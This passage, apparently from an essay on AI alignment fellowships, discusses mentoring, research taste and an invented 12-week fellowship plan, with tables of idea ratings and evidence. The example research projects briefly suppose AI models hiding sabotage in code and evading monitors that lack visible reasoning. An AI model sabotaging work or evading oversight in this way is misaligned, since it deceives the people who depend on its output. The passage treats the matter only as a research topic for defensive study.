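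More seriously, mentors could lose their reason for taking on beginners. Mentors get useful work from fellows in return for their time, and many could soon give that work to an agent. MATS's interviewees said that a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors already made hiring extremely selective. If mentors want fellows only for their ideas, they may accept mainly people who already have good taste. But agents may also free up some of the mentors' time for teaching. Nobody has measured either effect on alignment newcomers.

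### An example fellowship

A 12-week fellowship could combine an assigned project with a free choice. In this invented example, the mentor first assigns the fellow a planned project, testing whether one AI model can catch another hiding sabotage in code. The mentor also describes two alternatives and explains why they rejected them. The fellow writes down which of the three she would have picked and what she expects to find. She then works on the project for four weeks, with plenty of advice, but makes the day-to-day decisions herself. Agents do much of the coding, and she predicts each result before looking at it.

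In weeks five and six, she develops three ideas for a second project. She predicts the average score each will get from her own mentor and two mentors from other research areas. The mentors rate the ideas separately out of 10, then meet to discuss them.

| Idea | Her prediction | Her own mentor | Mentor B | Mentor C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test on a newer model | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5.7 |
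| Find out which kinds of sabotage go unnoticed, and why | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Work out how to catch sabotage by a model that doesn't write down its reasoning | 4 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5.0 |

Her predictions differ from her own mentor's ratings by an average of 0.3 points, but from Mentor B's by 3.3 and Mentor C's by 2.0. She has learned her own mentor's taste quickly and assumed that everyone shares it. The second idea is the safest choice. The third has the lowest average, but Mentor B thinks it is the best, so she should find out why before dropping it. A neglected but important problem could easily get ratings like these.

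She makes the final choice, even if her mentor would prefer another idea. She works on the project from week 7 to week 11, and decides in week 9 whether to continue or switch. In week 12, she proposes a third project without help, and researchers who don't know her then rate both the proposal and her reasons.

Some features of this plan have more support than others.

| Feature | Basis | Finding or guess? |
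|---|---|---|
| The mentor assigns the first project | Olah's suggestion that newcomers help with someone else's project, and the short timetable | Guess |
| The mentor explains the rejected projects | Polanyi's theory of apprenticeship | Guess |
| The mentor advises without taking over | Aarhus students with such supervisors rated themselves more independent | Finding, but only a correlation |
| She predicts results and ratings in writing | Nanda's experience | Guess |
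| She gets two weeks to develop ideas | Life scientists who spent longer on preparation did more novel work later | Finding, but only a correlation |
| She chooses the second project | Business students with assigned teammates did better work on ideas they chose | Experimental finding from another field |
| Three mentors rate separately first | Safety researchers working alone barely agreed in *TASTE* | Finding about disagreement; guess that several ratings improve her taste |
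| The assigned project comes first and lasts four weeks | No direct evidence | Guess |

The ratings wouldn't take much of the mentors' time. If each mentor spent ten minutes on each idea and an hour in discussion, a fellow's three mentors would together spend four and a half hours. For 120 fellows and 100 mentors, that is a little over five hours per mentor.

The fellow would give up more, because she would have only five weeks for the project she chose and would probably finish with less to publish. At the end of the winter 2023-24 programme, MATS found that over 60% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Many fellows might reasonably prefer to spend all 12 weeks on one good idea from their mentor.
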